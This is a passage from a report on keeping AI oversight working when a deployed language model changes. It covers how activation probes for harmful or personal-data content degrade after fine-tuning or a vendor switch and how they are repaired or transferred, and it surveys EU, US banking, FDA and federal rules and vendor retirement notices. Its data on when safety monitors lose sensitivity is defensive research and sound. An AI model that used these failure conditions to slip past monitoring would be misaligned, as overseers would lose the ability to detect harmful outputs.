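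| Task | AUROC before | Median fall in AUROC | Median fall in sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | 0.089 | 6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 0.024 | 10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 0.014 | 11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 0.005 | 3.3 points | 7.9% |

A third of these cells are quantised models, but only 16 of the 768 large drops followed quantisation. The combined figures therefore understate how often probes had a large drop after fine-tuning. The share must be at least 82% for the personal-data probes and at most 12% for the refusal-compliance probes.

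AUROC also greatly understates the loss when false alarms must be rare. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of true cases they caught fell by almost 12 percentage points.

Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow signal, made up of specific names and numbers, which fine-tuning can displace more easily than a broad one like harmfulness. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the models to remove personal data from text. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always damage the probe for it, since safety fine-tuning left the refusal-compliance probes mostly intact.

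Most of the probes read prompts. In a check on 12 cells, probes that read the model's responses lost 0.08 in AUROC, compared with 0.03 for those that read prompts. The check was small, but the larger loss is a concern for the insurer, which mainly needs to monitor responses.

A deployer with many probes may not be able to recheck them all at once. Duan therefore trained a program to predict each probe's loss from information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the kind of update, the layer, and how clearly the probe separated the two classes. He compared the predicted order of losses with the real one using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

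| Left out of the program's training data | Rank correlation | Best table of past averages |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| A whole family of updates | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| One monitoring task | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| One of the two models | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Duan checked the 30% of cells with the highest predicted risk and found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler orderings did. The result was weakest for a new model, where the gain over past averages was below the 0.05 he had set as his standard. The predictions can help a deployer decide what to test first, but they can't replace testing, even where the predicted risk is low.

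### Drift, erasure and repair

An update can make a probe fail by removing the information from the layer it reads (*erasure*) or by moving the information to a different direction (*drift*). Suppose fine-tuning causes drift by rotating every activation in the two-number model by 90 degrees. Unsafe requests now produce (−1, 3) and safe ones (−3, 1), and the old probe scores both at −4. The two kinds of request are still as far apart as before, and a new probe with weights 1 and 1 would score them at 2 and −2. Under erasure, both kinds might produce (2, 2), and no probe could separate them.

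Duan found mostly drift. New probes he trained on the updated models in 42 cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The deployer can reuse the old labels to retrain a probe that reads requests, since a harmful request is harmful whichever model receives it, but people have to label the new model's answers to retrain a probe that reads answers.

*Realignment* needs no labels. The deployer runs the same texts through the old and new models and finds the transformation A that best maps each new activation x′ to the old activation x. The old probe then scores Ax′ instead of x′. In the example, A rotates every new activation back by 90 degrees. The same transformation can be used for every probe at that layer.

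The deployer needs activations from both models because the new ones alone don't show where each cluster used to be. Someone who saw only clusters at (−1, 3) and (−3, 1) couldn't tell which of them had been at (3, 1). As a control, Duan matched new activations with old activations from the wrong texts, and the probes got much worse. A deployer therefore has to keep the old model running or save its activations for a fixed set of texts before the update. The saved activations take little space. With 4,096 activations per layer, one token per text and two bytes per number, 1,000 texts would need about 8 megabytes per layer.

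Duan tried this repair on 216 cells, of which 111 were stale enough to need it, and it repaired all 111. His standard was lenient, counting a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Typical results were much better, with the personal-data probes returning to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmful-request probes to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

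This standard uses only AUROC, so the deployer should still check a realigned probe's flags at the old threshold against labelled examples.

### Probes that survived heavier retraining

Some probes lose almost no performance even after the model undergoes much heavier training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model: the developer's own chat model and a version that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples curated with its stronger R1 model. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompts used for training and testing, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set.

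This happened even though the direction from safe to unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Under simple assumptions, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between the classes, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the DeepSeek models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, always more than cos θ.

One likely reason is that part of the change didn't affect the probes' scores. In the two-number model, adding 5 to both activations of every request wouldn't change any score, because the weights 1 and −1 make the two additions cancel out. The angle of the turn didn't predict the change in AUROC, so measuring it can't replace testing the probe.

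Tsatsos and Duan disagree partly because of the choice of task. Tsatsos trained on the same prompts that Duan used for refusal-compliance, the most stable of Duan's four tasks.

The position a probe reads may also matter. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model answers, whereas Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship lost little accuracy when moved between base models and their final versions, provided they read the text itself. At the last position, however, four of six model families had at least one set of texts for which even probes trained on the final version were less accurate than those trained on the base model. An update may therefore preserve information about a text but weaken it at the position many probes read.

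A probe's false alarm rate can rise after a model change even if its AUROC stays steady, so an insurer that checks only AUROC could miss the increase. On the base models, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The same probes, at the same threshold, flagged 38% to 68% on the DeepSeek models.

Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier that used only the prompt's characters. On the separate set of prompts, the text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.64 and the probes between 0.67 and 0.84. Where the probes' advantage is as small as 0.03, the insurer would do better to monitor the text, because the text classifier gives a prompt the same score whichever model receives it.

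### Moving a probe to another vendor's model

Duan's updates all kept the model's architecture, so each layer in the new model had an obvious counterpart in the old one. Models from different vendors may have no such match, so Bakker and Louizos rely on each text's distances from shared anchor texts. They measure distance as the angle between two lists of activations, u and v:

s(u, v) = arccos[u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)]

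Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The full description of a text x is

R(x) = [s(g(x), g(a₁)), s(g(x), g(a₂)), …, s(g(x), g(aₖ))]

where a₁ to aₖ are the anchors and g(x) joins the activations from every layer into one list. For Llama-3.1-8B, g(x) contains 131,072 numbers. With 300 anchors, R(x) contains only 300.

A small example shows why a probe trained on these distances can work on another model. Suppose an unsafe request produces the activation (3, 1) in the first model, and two anchors produce (1, 0) and (0, 1). The request is about 18 degrees from the first anchor and 72 degrees from the second. If a second model's activations are the same but rotated by 90 degrees, the request produces (−1, 3) and the anchors produce (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The angles are still 18 and 72 degrees, so the probe gives the same score.

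The method works to the extent that separately trained models place the same texts near to each other or far apart, since real models are not exact rotations of one another. On the pair of Llama and Mistral models where ordinary probes had averaged 0.48, anchored probes averaged 0.94. To set up a new model, a deployer only has to run the anchors through it once, and 100 anchors usually worked about as well as 400.

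Bakker and Louizos tested the method on small groups of open models, treating each model in turn as the new one. For each new model, they used the existing probe that transferred best among the other models in the group. The last column gives the share of above-chance AUROC that the transferred probes kept.

| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Moved from another model | Share kept |
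|---|---|---|---|
| Which option the model will choose in a trivia question | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Which option is correct | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Whether a safety classifier will label the answer unsafe | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Whether a mathematical solution will turn out correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

The highest share is the least useful, because the deployer sees the model's choice a moment later. The mathematics result is more impressive. From only the first 128 tokens of a solution, a probe moved from another model predicted the finished solution's correctness about as well as a probe trained on the new model itself, which reached 0.779. Choosing the probe in advance helped, since moved probes averaged 0.752 without that step.

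Anchors may also help with updates. Bakker and Louizos quantised or fine-tuned two Qwen models in a test modelled on Duan's. Anchored refusal-compliance probes that combined several layers held up better than ordinary ones. But Bakker and Louizos didn't repeat the test for personal data, the task on which Duan's probes had failed most often.

### Where the transfer fails

Transfer was much less reliable when the new model came from outside the original group. On mathematics, probes moved to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the model's internals contained useful information that the transferred probes missed. The failure may be partly due to GPT-OSS-20B's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's components. However, trivia probes transferred well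 to the same model, so successful transfer on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

Safety probes also transferred unevenly to outside families. The table shows AUROC on BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, two public collections of prompts:

| New model | BeaverTails: moved probe | BeaverTails: probe trained on this model | Toxic-chat: moved probe | Toxic-chat: probe trained on this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
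| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.951 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.856 | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.852 | 0.669 | 0.731 |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain. Each test contained 200 answers, and only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' answers were unsafe, so a typical test had between two and ten unsafe answers. The losses on Gemma and GPT-OSS still appeared on Toxic-chat, which had at least about twice as many unsafe answers.

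Probes transferred poorly to weak models. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 56% of two-choice questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and probes trained on the other models did no better than chance on it. Transfer also depended on model size. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe, but a probe trained on the larger model scored only 0.505 on the smaller one. A deployer could therefore develop a probe cheaply on a small model for use on a larger one in the same family, but shouldn't assume that a probe developed on the larger model will work on the smaller one.

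Transfer is harder when the data changes along with the model. When Bakker and Louizos trained safety probes on BeaverTails and moved them to both a new model and Toxic-chat, the average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.796 in the reverse direction. An insurer that trained a probe on public prompts and moved it to a new model reading claim files would be changing both the model and the data.

Nobody can yet predict every failed transfer. In the trivia tests, transfer was closely related to how often the new model answered correctly, but measuring that requires the labels the deployer hoped to avoid. Measuring the distance between new texts and their nearest anchors requires no labels, but Bakker and Louizos found that this distance was only moderately related to the loss of accuracy.

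### Thresholds on the new model

Losses are larger at the low false-positive rates a deployer needs. With 10% of safe answers wrongly flagged, anchored probes trained on the same model caught 82% of unsafe answers on BeaverTails, and moved probes caught 64%. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 66% and 53%.

Even a 10% false-positive rate is too high for most deployers. If 100 of 10,000 answers were unsafe, the moved BeaverTails probe would catch 64 of them and wrongly flag 990 safe ones, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct. By comparison, Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

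If failures are rare, a deployer can at least set the probe's false-positive rate on a new model without labels. If it sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, the false-positive rate is between 9.1% and 10.1%, depending on how many of the 100 unsafe answers the probe flags. This controls false alarms but doesn't measure how many unsafe answers the probe misses, which requires labelled failures from the new model. The deployer can test both the probe and the LLM judge on the 1,000 outputs that people label when a new model arrives, though these may contain only about 20 failures.

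### Who can move a probe

A deployer can use these methods only if it can read the new model's activations. Kramár and colleagues could put probes into Gemini because Google runs the model. The insurer rents its models, so it can't realign a probe or compare activations with anchors. A deployer that replaced a model on its own servers with a rented one would lose its probe and have to rely on monitors that read text.

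A deployer that runs open models itself has more options. If it moves the same weights to another hosting company that gives it access to the activations, the coordinates stay the same. Even quantising the weights may do little harm. If it fine-tunes the model, it can realign or retrain the probe. If it switches to another developer's model, it can try anchors.

All of this evidence comes from open models, most with 2 to 32 billion parameters. It is unclear how well probes would transfer between the much larger models behind commercial endpoints, and only researchers with access to the internals of both models could test this.

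## What laws and supervisors require when a model changes

An insurer that replaces its own model with a rented one may lose its probes, but it keeps its legal duties. If the law attaches a duty to a use, such as ranking job applicants, the duty continues whichever model does the ranking. If the law attaches it to a particular model, the insurer may have to produce its evidence again for the new one.

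### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and safety components of regulated products. The duties apply to the whole system, based on its *intended purpose*, whichever language model it runs on. The insurer's letters about storm damage don't appear to be a listed use, although pricing life and health insurance is. But suppose the insurer also buys a tool for ranking job applicants from a software company, which built it on another vendor's language model. The software company is then the tool's *provider*, and the insurer is its *deployer*.

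The high-risk duties don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. Systems that are high-risk because of their use must comply by 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products by 2 August 2028, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). A private company's tool already on the market by its deadline comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A later change of model could therefore bring such a tool under the rules.

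Once the duties apply, the provider must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The deployer must monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the tool presents a risk must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Insurers and banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules in EU financial law.

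These duties continue when the model changes. But they apply to each system separately, so a pooled rate for all the insurer's AI wouldn't show whether the recruitment tool still complied.

### When a change creates a new system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Act treats the modified system as a new one, so it needs a new assessment.

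CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, applies this definition to a similar recruitment tool. In one variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update.

Suppose the software company's assessment planned for a new model every year and required an AUROC of at least 0.85 for applicants in every age group. The next model reaches 0.88 overall but only 0.80 for applicants over 50. The company had planned for a new model but not for a score below the minimum, so it would probably need a new assessment. If every group had reached at least 0.85, the company would have a good argument that it didn't need one.

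It is unclear how much a provider can plan for in this way. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act expressly exempts changes the provider determined in advance, but installing a different model may not count as learning. The general definition is more helpful to the provider because it excludes any change foreseen in the initial assessment. In June 2026, CERRE was still waiting for the European Commission's guidelines on the question.

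A company can reuse some of its old evidence in a new assessment. CERRE points to the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general guidance on EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. After a change of model, the software company could probably reuse its account of how recruiters review the rankings, but it would have to measure accuracy and bias again.

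Changes to oversight may also count as modifying the system. CERRE's proposed list of relevant changes includes replacing guardrails, changing safety thresholds and transferring responsibility for monitoring. If the recruitment tool's built-in monitor is out of date and the insurer raises the monitor's threshold to stop false alarms, the insurer may have to ask whether it has modified the system.

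CERRE argues that routine updates should normally stay outside these rules, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. Apple and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the project, and both would benefit from that reading, although CERRE states that the views are the author's own. As a safeguard, the paper suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

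The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. If the software company sends 1% of live applications to a new model, an authority might treat this as development work or as the deployment of a modified system. Providers of high-risk systems can run real-world tests under a regulated procedure that requires a registered plan and the informed consent of the people involved. A parallel run in which recruiters never see the new model's rankings would probably be easier to defend.

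### When a deployer becomes a provider

If the insurer itself replaces the model in the recruitment tool, and the change is substantial, the insurer becomes the provider of the resulting system. It also becomes a provider if it uses a general-purpose chat system to build its own tool for ranking applicants, even if the technical work involves little more than a prompt template, because the new purpose makes the system high-risk. If the insurer later moves that tool to another vendor's model, it has to decide for itself whether the move requires a new assessment.

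CERRE also describes less clear cases, such as personnel staff who rank candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. If such use made the employer a provider, many deployers would become providers without building anything.

The original provider normally has to help the new one with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An insurer that ignored such a restriction could therefore have all the duties of a provider but little of the information it needed to fulfil them. A separate rule requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the high-risk system's provider on the information and access they will supply. This rule has no such exception, and CERRE considers it unclear how the two rules fit together.

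The Act also has few rules on how companies should notify one another of modifications. Unless its contract guarantees notice, the provider of a high-risk tool might therefore discover an update to the underlying model only through its own tests for changes.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, have separate duties that attach to the model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies such a model may become the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that is 10²⁵ operations, far more than an insurer would use to fine-tune a model on its letters. Replacing one vendor's model with another's modifies neither model,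 so it doesn't trigger this rule.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but they reflect the European Commission's interpretation of the law and will guide its enforcement. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

Even a company that passes the threshold may be exempt if it uses the modified model only internally, unless the internal process is essential to a service for outsiders. The insurer could lose this exemption without any technical change to its model for staff questions if staff began to rely on the model's answers when dealing with customers.

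### US banks and the new guidance on models

US bank regulators have traditionally set expectations for each individual model. Their main guidance for 15 years was SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators. Under SR 26-2, a bank generally *validates* a covered model before first using it, by evaluating whether it performs as expected and where its limits are. The bank then monitors whether the model keeps performing as expected when products, clients and market conditions change.

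A replacement is a different model, so it would normally need its own validation. If the business need is urgent, a bank may start using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring in the meantime. When to validate a model again after smaller changes depends partly on how frequent and extensive they are.

The agencies consider validation of vendor products an important element of managing model risk, even though a bank may not receive the vendor's code, data or methodology. They describe it as sound practice to understand the product's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking that it is accurate, reliable and fit for its purpose. A bank that can't examine how a model works may find it more practical to use interpretability measures or compare it with other models, though comparison is usually the realistic option for a rented model.

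The guidance also recommends assessing model risk "both individually and in aggregate". Aggregate risk includes reliance on shared data, assumptions or methods that could affect several models at once. A bank that kept both pooled and per-model charts would have evidence for both assessments.

The guidance is not binding, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

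The guidance also doesn't cover generative and agentic AI, the models discussed here. Footnote 3 calls them "novel and rapidly evolving" and says "they are not within the scope of this guidance". It adds that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for tools outside the guidance.

Most commentary has taken the exclusion as a sign that regulators are stepping back, according to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker. The article argues instead that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework. The footnote's wording supports that explanation, and its last part makes it hard to read the exclusion as permission to use generative AI without controls. Still, a bank can't cite SR 26-2 as the source of a duty to validate its language models.

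### Examining how banks use generative AI

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the one of the three agencies that supervises national banks, has since addressed the gap. It announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 4 November 2026, the OCC introduced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence.

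The OCC's framework focuses mainly on how a bank uses an AI system. The OCC suggests classifying risk by the potential consequences of a failure, how much agency the system has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. If a bank replaces the model behind its payment agent but leaves the agent's permissions alone, the consequences of a mistake stay much the same, so most of the classification should too. Part of it could change, because examiners may also consider whether the bank relies on in-house or third-party models, as the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.

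The evidence may need updating even if the classification stays the same. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the OCC recognises that validating a system at a single point in time may be insufficient if model updates, prompts or third-party modifications change its behaviour. For example, if a model is silently updated soon after a bank's annual validation in January, the bank might rely on outdated evidence for most of the year.

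The OCC's supervisory framework creates no new requirements, and the agency doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework's wording is mostly permissive, with lists of what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. An examiner could ask how a bank would notice a model update, but the framework doesn't require the bank to run a particular test.

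### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that qualifies as a medical device. A manufacturer normally has to judge whether each significant change to a device requires a new submission to the agency. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

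The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan into three parts. For a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays, the *description of modifications* might state that the manufacturer will retrain it on images from new scanners. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the program, test it against fixed criteria and release the update. It might require the new version to catch at least as many fractures as the old one without flagging more healthy bones. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

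Retraining the same program fits this format well, but replacing its base model is harder. The plan would have to describe the replacement specifically enough for the FDA to judge it, keep the device within its intended use, and include tests the manufacturer could complete before release. That might be possible for a move between two existing models, but it seems much less likely for a model a vendor has yet to develop. A silent update would not fit, because the manufacturer could not test it before it reached patients. These conclusions are inferred from how the plans work, and the FDA might judge a particular device differently.

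A plan for one device also doesn't protect other systems that depend on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds afterwards. The provider retrains the risk system on a larger, more recent population, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The update follows a plan declared in advance, so it would probably not be a substantial modification under EU law. But the alarm system now receives different risk scores from those its makers tested it on, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The hospital would have to monitor the alarm system separately to find out.

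### Federal contracts and NIST's report

In Memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies that buy AI to guard against dependence on one vendor through contract terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and clear pricing. It also told them to seek notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components to a system under contract. A new base model would presumably count as a component. The memo is directed at agencies, so a vendor has to give notice only if the contract requires it.

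These regimes leave organisations to work out most of the monitoring methods themselves. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues collects practitioners' accounts of how difficult this is, but imposes no duties. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, which included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report's six categories of monitoring cover:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
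- operations, or whether the service stays consistent
- human factors, or how people and the system interact
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts on people

Practitioners mostly wanted to know how to measure functionality, but for compliance they were less sure what to measure, and some found it hard to keep up with changing policies. One asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when failures were so common.

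Participants complained that they couldn't see what outside application providers did with their data. In some organisations, staff also use AI services through personal accounts, so their questions and the answers never reach the employer's log. An insurer could therefore have a complete record of its approved models and still not know which models its staff had used.

Some participants also said vendors released new features faster than their organisations could check that the features complied with policy and could be monitored. Others had trouble keeping technical and policy documents up to date. One participant asked "How to detect when a model becomes stale?", and another wondered how to interpret drift when monitoring leads to quick interventions. For example, if a deployer corrects a prompt every time failures rise, the failure rate may look stable while the model itself gets worse.

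The table compares what each regime attaches to and what happens when an organisation changes a model.

| Regime | What it attaches to | What a change of model triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The system and its intended purpose | A new conformity assessment if the change is substantial; whoever makes the change may become the provider; monitoring continues in any case |
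| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model and its provider | Nothing for a deployer that only switches models; provider duties for one that modifies a model heavily |
| SR 26-2, US banks | Each model, and the bank's models together; not generative or agentic AI | Normally validation before first use, though the guidance is not enforceable |
| OCC framework, US national banks | The use and its potential consequences | No fixed step; examiners may consider whether validation has kept up with updates |
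| FDA change control plans | The medical device and the changes described in its plan | No new submission if the change follows the plan; otherwise the manufacturer judges whether it needs one |
| Memo M-25-22, US federal agencies | The contract between agency and vendor | Advance notice of new AI components, if the contract requires it |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Nothing; it records practices and difficulties | Nothing |

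## What carries over when an organisation switches vendor

An organisation may have to move its oversight to a new model by a deadline it didn't set if its vendor retires the current model or a takeover ends the contract.

### How much notice deployers got in 2026

Cursor, a coding program that offers models from several vendors, nearly lost access to OpenAI's models. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest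 the contract provided for. It withheld any newer models from Cursor in the meantime.

OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access to its models. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, now called Grok Build, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Switching vendors by the original deadline therefore proved unnecessary, but teams that stayed spent almost three weeks not knowing when their access would end.

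Cursor's chief executive had played down the threat, saying that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. That figure covers the whole platform, and a customer that used an OpenAI model for all its code reviews would have had to switch models for every review.

Retirements are more predictable, but the notice varies widely. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. Developers could still call GPT-4o directly, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* page now lists 14 January 2027 as the end of that access, with notice dated 14 October, three months earlier. Under the policy on that page, OpenAI gives less than its usual six months' notice only for safety or compliance concerns, but the page includes no reason for the shorter period. A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum describes a shutdown "without required notice".

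| Change | Announced | Date of change | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Cursor loses OpenAI's models | 28 August 2026 | 12 November 2026, later withdrawn | 76 days |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 leave the API (the service for developers) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| GPT-5 and o3 leave the API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |

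GPT-5.5 disappeared from ChatGPT more gradually. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a user called ShaggyBeats complained that all but the lowest GPT-5.5 settings now ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and added that OpenAI's emails went to a promotions folder. By the end of October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* no longer listed GPT-5.5, although developers could still call it through the API and had been given no shutdown date. If the insurer's staff had been using GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT while its letter software used the API, only the staff would have changed models.

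A vendor may change its recommended replacement for a retiring model even within a six-month notice period. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for o3. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol by mid-November and GPT-6.2 Sol by 1 December. A deployer that had tested GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it, but had no test results for GPT-6.2 Sol.

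### What the deployer keeps

When the insurer switches vendor, it keeps the parts of its oversight that describe what may happen to claimants and who has to act. These include the definition of a wrong summary, the highest failure rate the board accepts, the person who can suspend a model, and the steps staff take after a harmful letter. A simple test of whether a rule carries over is whether it still makes sense without the vendor's name.

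Higher prices may tempt the board to change one of these. TecAdmin lists a million input tokens at $0.25 for GPT-5 mini and $1 for its recommended replacement, and the price of output rises from $2 to $5. If a cheaper model fails 4% of the time and the board's ceiling is 3%, raising the ceiling would let the board use that model and stay within budget. Nothing about the claimants has changed, so the board should record this as a decision to accept more harm, not as a technical adjustment.

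Logs carry over too, if the insurer holds them in a format that other software can read. They remain evidence about the old model, and the requests they record are useful for testing the new one. Material on the vendor's own platform is less certain to carry over. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools and its store of reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. A customer that kept its test set or prompts there had to move them even if it kept the same model.

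### What it has to measure again

After switching vendor, an organisation can still use test sets, output monitors, alert limits and a set amount of human review, but its existing numbers for them come from the old model. The insurer can send the same test requests to the new model, but it can't draw conclusions until it has the new answers.

A test set made from an old model's failures can exaggerate how much a new model improves on it. Suppose the insurer has saved 50 requests that its old summariser got wrong. The old model's recorded score is 0 out of 50 because the insurer saved only failures. If a new model gets 40 right, it looks far better, but the old model's answers vary, so it might also get some right on a second try. The insurer should run both models again. Even then, the set is built from the old model's weaknesses and may miss the new model's.

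Settings may not carry over exactly either. TecAdmin notes that GPT-5 accepted a reasoning effort of "minimal", but two of its recommended successors don't have that setting, and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't accept "none". A deployer that ran GPT-5 at its lowest effort therefore has to choose a new setting and measure failures at that setting. These models all come from one vendor, and switching to another will probably change more settings.

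The organisation needs to test the output monitor on a labelled sample of the new model's answers and set the alert limits from the results. The amount of human review depends on how often the monitor flags those answers. Suppose it flags 3% of the old model's 20,000 summaries a quarter, but 5% of the new model's because they are longer. Reviewers then have 1,000 summaries to read instead of 600, which at two minutes each takes 33 hours instead of 20.

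### What it loses

Validation results, explanations and probes are specific to one set of weights, so they can't be relied on for another vendor's model. The insurer should still keep the old results, because an auditor or a claimant may ask about a letter from last year. A deployer with access to both models' internals can sometimes repair a probe or move it to the new model, but the insurer can't because it rents its models.

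An organisation that switches vendor can take its fine-tuning examples with it, but the fine-tuned weights stay with the old vendor. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's existing customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. If the insurer had fine-tuned an OpenAI model as its judge, it could keep using that judge until OpenAI shut down the base model, but it couldn't train a successor on that platform.

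Vendors' safety filters are easy to overlook. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 has real-time safeguards that may refuse some biological and cybersecurity requests or require additional checks. If the old vendor's filter blocked a kind of harmful answer before it reached the insurer, the insurer's logs contain no such answers, and it can't tell how often the model would have produced them. After a switch, the insurer might only discover that the new vendor has no equivalent filter when a customer receives a harmful answer.

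The new endpoint may also return less information. Monitors that read a model's reasoning stop working if the new vendor hides it, and the cheapest test for detecting model changes needs token probabilities, which most endpoints don't return. The insurer should check what the endpoint returns before signing a contract, because relabelling can't recover missing information.

### Replacing one of three vendors

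Suppose the vendor of the insurer's summariser gives 92 days' notice that it will withdraw the model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. The insurer keeps its other two vendors. The summariser writes 20,000 summaries a quarter, of which 2% are wrong, and the board accepts at most 3%.

The insurer spends the first two weeks on an inventory. Its log shows which programs called the retiring model, but may miss uses that staff built on their own. Kellogg and colleagues expect this in hospitals, where individuals refine prompts for private use without reporting them, and suggest offering recognition and resources to those who do report them. The insurer also has to read the retirement notice closely. In *Clarification needed*, a developer using a dated version of GPT-5 mini asks whether OpenAI's shutdown covers only that version or the general name as well. OpenAI's list includes both.

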